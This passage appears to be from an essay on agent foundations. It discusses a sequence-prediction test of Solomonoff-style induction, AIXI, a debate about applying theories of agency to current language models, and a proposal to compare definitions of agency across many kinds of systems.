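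The prediction could have failed, so it is a real test, but "reasonably well" needs a comparison. A simple program that predicts whichever digit has usually followed the last three would also do well on 010101. It would do badly on 1 01 001 0001 00001, where each run of 0s is one longer than the one before, because the last three digits don't show when the next 1 is due. A short program can produce this sequence, so a language model that predicted the 1s correctly would be better evidence for Wyeth's idea.

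Even a perfect result would concern prediction, and something can predict well without having goals, as a weather model does. Wyeth described the idea behind the test as at least "learning foundations". AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's method with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth's test is relevant only to the predictive half of such a theory.

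In 2026, in the discussion where a critic objected to Critch's boundaries, another reader complained that researchers hardly ever apply this mathematics to existing models. The reader had ended a talk on the field with questions that a theory of all agents ought to help answer, such as how Gemini updates its beliefs or which decision theory ChatGPT follows. In most of the papers the reader had seen, researchers just asked a model what it would do in a decision puzzle. This requires no mathematical theory of agency, and the model's answer may not match what it does.

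Others in the discussion replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and that easy experiments on current models may teach us very little about it. One of them would rather spend decades developing ways to study what we can't yet observe than study everything that is already easy to examine. But a theory of all agents should also apply to the ones we can study now. Another participant suggested starting with one of the DeepSeek models, if its design and training are fully public.

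Researchers could also test the premise about vagueness more directly by applying several definitions of agency to the same hundred systems, from thermostats and bacteria to trading programs and language models that use tools, and recording where the definitions disagree. If the disagreements disappeared once everyone used the same variables and timescale, that would suggest agency has an exact definition, as computation does. If they remained, and each definition proved useful for a different purpose, "agent" would seem much more like "table", a word with no single exact definition to find.
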